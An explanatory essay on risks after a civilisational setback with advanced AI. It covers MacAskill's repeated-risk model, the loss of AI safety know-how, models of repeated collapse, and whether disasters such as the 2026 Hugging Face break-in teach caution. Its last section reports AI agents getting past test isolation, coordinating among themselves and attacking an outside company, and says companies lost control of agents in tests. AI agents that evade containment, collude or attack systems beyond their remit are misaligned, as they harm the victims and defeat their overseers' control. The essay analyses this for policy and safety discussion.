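MacAskill expects a second attempt at developing advanced AI to be more dangerous than the first. He thinks the present world is on track to handle it unusually well, though he calls that a low bar, so a later society would probably do worse. In one of his examples, the risk is 5 per cent the first time and 20 per cent the second, so a 10 per cent chance of a setback adds about two percentage points, or 40 per cent of the original risk. But nobody can check whether our society is doing unusually well, because we have no others to compare it with.

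Surviving once may also be evidence that the problem is manageable. A reader of MacAskill's draft suggested that controlling AI might be like tossing a coin that has either two heads or two tails, so that the first toss reveals how every later toss will land. With a fair coin, every attempt would be dangerous. MacAskill agreed that this possibility makes a second attempt less risky than the first would otherwise suggest. Some danger would remain, because a later society might use different methods or be in more of a hurry.

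The model changes the importance of some disasters more than others. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 0.1 per cent. MacAskill supposes there is also a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after people have survived the arrival of advanced AI, and a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe when their descendants face that arrival again. This adds half a percentage point, raising the existential risk from nuclear war to about 0.6 per cent, or six times Ord's figure.

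Facing the same danger again also limits Q, the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe. If survivors were certain to rebuild but then faced a 10 per cent risk of permanent loss from advanced AI, Q could be no higher than 90 per cent. A war that came before anyone had built such AI would not have created this risk, though, because people would have faced it anyway. A war makes people face the risk an extra time only if they had already built advanced AI and survived it.

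### Losing the knowledge of how to make AI safe

A second attempt would be much safer if people still had the methods that worked the first time. MacAskill expects people to lose most of those methods unless someone makes a special effort to preserve them.

Most research on AI safety exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power. A consumer model left unpowered may start losing data after a few years. Hard disks keep data longer, but their moving parts deteriorate, and a technician may need a dust-free room to safely start one that has sat unused for decades. Data centres need constant cooling and maintenance.

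Another reader objected that digital files are so easy to copy that no single device has to last. That is true as long as factories still make new devices. Suppose 1,000 drives hold the same file, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year. About five would still work after 50 years, and the chance that even one worked after 100 years would be about 3 per cent. The files could therefore survive a short break in manufacturing, but probably not the century or more that Rodriguez thinks industry would take to return.

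Survivors who found an intact copy of an old AI system would also need a computer that could run it. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some software will not start until it connects to the seller's servers. MacAskill therefore thinks it very unlikely that people could simply switch an old, trustworthy AI system back on.

They would probably lack experts too. Much of the skill is tacit, such as knowing which training methods work in practice and how to interpret a system's odd behaviour. If 2,000 people had this skill and a disaster killed 99 per cent of humanity, about 20 of them would be left, scattered across the world and busy finding food. The same disaster would leave at least ten million subsistence farmers, so farming skills would be much less likely to be lost.

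There are reasons to be less pessimistic. Survivors would know that an earlier civilisation had built advanced AI, and they would have strong financial reasons to recover its records. The most important ideas might fit in a small book. People might also rediscover safety methods while relearning how to build capable AI, because some of today's training techniques make AI both safer and more capable. However, losing some of this knowledge could be worse than losing all of it, if people remembered how to build powerful AI but forgot how to control it.

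To prevent such losses, MacAskill suggests recording the main findings on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal and keeping copies in several places. Paper and microfilm can last for centuries, and people can read them with simple tools. Quartz glass and DNA may also store data for a very long time, but reading them takes equipment that survivors might not have. He also proposes refuges, secure and well-supplied sites where people could maintain advanced skills through a disaster.

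A printed archive would bring only a small benefit in this model, so the best argument for it is that it would be cheap. If *p* and *q* are both 10 per cent, an archive that halved the risk of the second attempt would lower the total from 10.9 to 10.45 per cent. Reducing the risk of the first attempt from 10 to 9 per cent would lower the total by about one percentage point.

### Whether advanced AI would prevent later disasters

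This matters only if a civilisation that has advanced AI under control can still collapse. MacAskill thinks very large mistakes could still happen in the first few decades, because protection would spread more slowly than many people expect. Several rival states might have powerful AI at the same time, and AI could make it easier to design a pathogen years before most countries had adequate defences. If such AI instead prevented wars and pandemics, as many people would expect, *q* would be close to zero.

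One reader thought 10 per cent was too high for *q*, because robots do not catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few AI systems could preserve the skills of nearly every trade. If *q* were 1 per cent, the total risk would be only 10.1 per cent. The argument is stronger for a pandemic than for a nuclear war, which could destroy data centres and the power stations that supply them.

The answer also depends on when the first attempt counts as over. MacAskill originally wrote that it ends when the world has stable, trustworthy superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and reasonably good global government. A reader pointed out that it is hard to see how such a world would collapse, and MacAskill agreed that the attempt should count as over earlier, once people know how to control superintelligence.

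MacAskill also sees a modest argument here for letting one broadly trusted coalition control the strongest AI, because fewer governments could then start a global war. He acknowledges that a bad coalition could make its rule permanent. Rivals might also attack to stop the coalition from gaining that control, causing the setback its founders hoped to avoid.

### Models of repeated collapse

MacAskill's model covers only setbacks that come after people have survived advanced AI. A researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum has modelled a longer history, in which civilisation may collapse at various stages and rebuild many times. The stages include bare survival, farming, early industry, the present period of dangerous technology, and settlements on other planets. The model is a Markov chain, which assigns a probability to each move from one stage to another. The history ends when humanity dies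 out or settles other star systems, where hardly any single disaster could reach everyone.

In the simplest version, the odds are the same after every collapse. In a more detailed version, they can get worse, because each civilisation uses up some of the coal, phosphorus and other materials that are easiest to reach. The invented figures below illustrate this by assuming that a third collapse leaves too few resources for another attempt.

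| | Reaches safety | Dies out | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Second attempt | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Third attempt | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If every attempt had the odds in the top row, humanity's chance of eventually reaching safety would be 60 / (60 + 10), or about 86 per cent. A collapse would not change that long-run chance, however many people it killed. With the worsening odds in the table, the chance of reaching safety falls from 75 per cent at the start to 50 per cent after one collapse.

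If later attempts do get harder, a disaster that destroys materials is worse than one that leaves them behind. The researcher suggests that a nuclear war could therefore do more long-term harm than a pandemic with the same death toll, because survivors of a pandemic could reuse the metal and machinery in intact cities. Even an economic depression could raise the risk of collapse by delaying the point at which the world reaches safety. If the chance of collapse is 0.2 per cent each year until then, a ten-year delay adds about two percentage points to the risk.

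The researcher guesses that, under some plausible assumptions, humanity could lose almost as much of its future through a collapse as through extinction. This is much more pessimistic than MacAskill's view, but the researcher had not estimated the probabilities when publishing the models, and admits that the models represent AI only crudely.

### Whether a disaster teaches caution

Survivors might handle AI more carefully if they knew it had nearly destroyed them. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the head of one AI company expects governments to regulate AI effectively only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considers this the best case, because otherwise a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might come later.

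Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, think this hope is misplaced. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A warning shot is an incident that alerts people to a greater danger while they can still prevent it. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster people survive would almost certainly involve a weaker system. People might also draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

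Yudkowsky and Soares cite Covid-19 as evidence that people learn little from disasters. Researchers still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares expected that possibility alone to make governments ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. By August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction. MacAskill has similar doubts about learning from disasters, and does not think the 1918 influenza pandemic prepared the world for Covid-19. A reader disagreed, pointing to how quickly scientists developed vaccines. MacAskill and the reader may both be right, since people can get better at responding to a disease without becoming more careful about its causes.

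Yudkowsky and Soares think people can learn from disasters if they understand what went wrong. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the next seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Nobody can yet trace an AI system's misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so companies retrain the system until the misbehaviour becomes rare.

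The claim that superintelligence gives no warning is plausible for a system that greatly outmatches people. It is less plausible for the years before such a system exists, when less capable AI systems might try to escape control and fail. Those failed attempts would show that AI can act against its developers' wishes, but they could not show whether the same safeguards would stop a stronger system.

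A separate analysis, by researchers who also favour a halt, lists what must be true for a warning to change policy. The warning has to come early enough for people to act, and it should be sudden, shocking and unexpected. The public has to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development instead of demanding more. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready.

By these standards, even a terrible pandemic might not serve as a warning. Investigators could struggle to prove that the people who made the pathogen had used AI, and doctors would want AI's help to fight it. This would be even harder to prove after a collapse, when most laboratories and company records might be gone. A cyberattack is easier to trace, but its effect on the public depends on how it disrupts daily life. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern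 United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack made a much stronger impression on the public than the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which was technically more advanced.

The researchers conclude that perhaps no warning would produce an adequate response, but they count a response as adequate only if it restrains AI development. If a disaster led governments to improve air filters and stockpile masks, they would consider that a failure, even though these measures could save many lives in the next pandemic.

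### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which METR published in August.

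The aftermath is a small test of how people respond to a warning while their institutions are intact. OpenAI announced the break-in itself, so nobody could doubt that AI was responsible. But the incident was mild. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and most people would not have noticed any effect on their daily lives.

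OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting agents' internet access and adding more monitoring. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. On 29 September, however, it presented new products that could do more without supervision, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

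American politicians reacted quickly at first, but progress then slowed. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

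On 29 September President Trump announced a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu describes it as industry self-regulation.

The next day, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told a Senate hearing, "These are our warning shots." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that two senators worried that slowing down would help China, while a third doubted that a government as controlling as China's would allow unrestrained AI agents. The senators could agree that the incident was serious and still disagree about whether to slow AI development.

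People also cannot learn from incidents that companies keep to themselves. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A company spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant and a court order to change how the company works, which could have more effect than the fines.

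By early December Congress was considering much stronger measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals, one of them still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. One would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The White House had meanwhile given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This was a much stronger response than the indifference Yudkowsky and Soares saw after earlier warnings, but the break-in was one of several incidents that year and may not be the only cause. Nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had yet to act on any of the three proposals.
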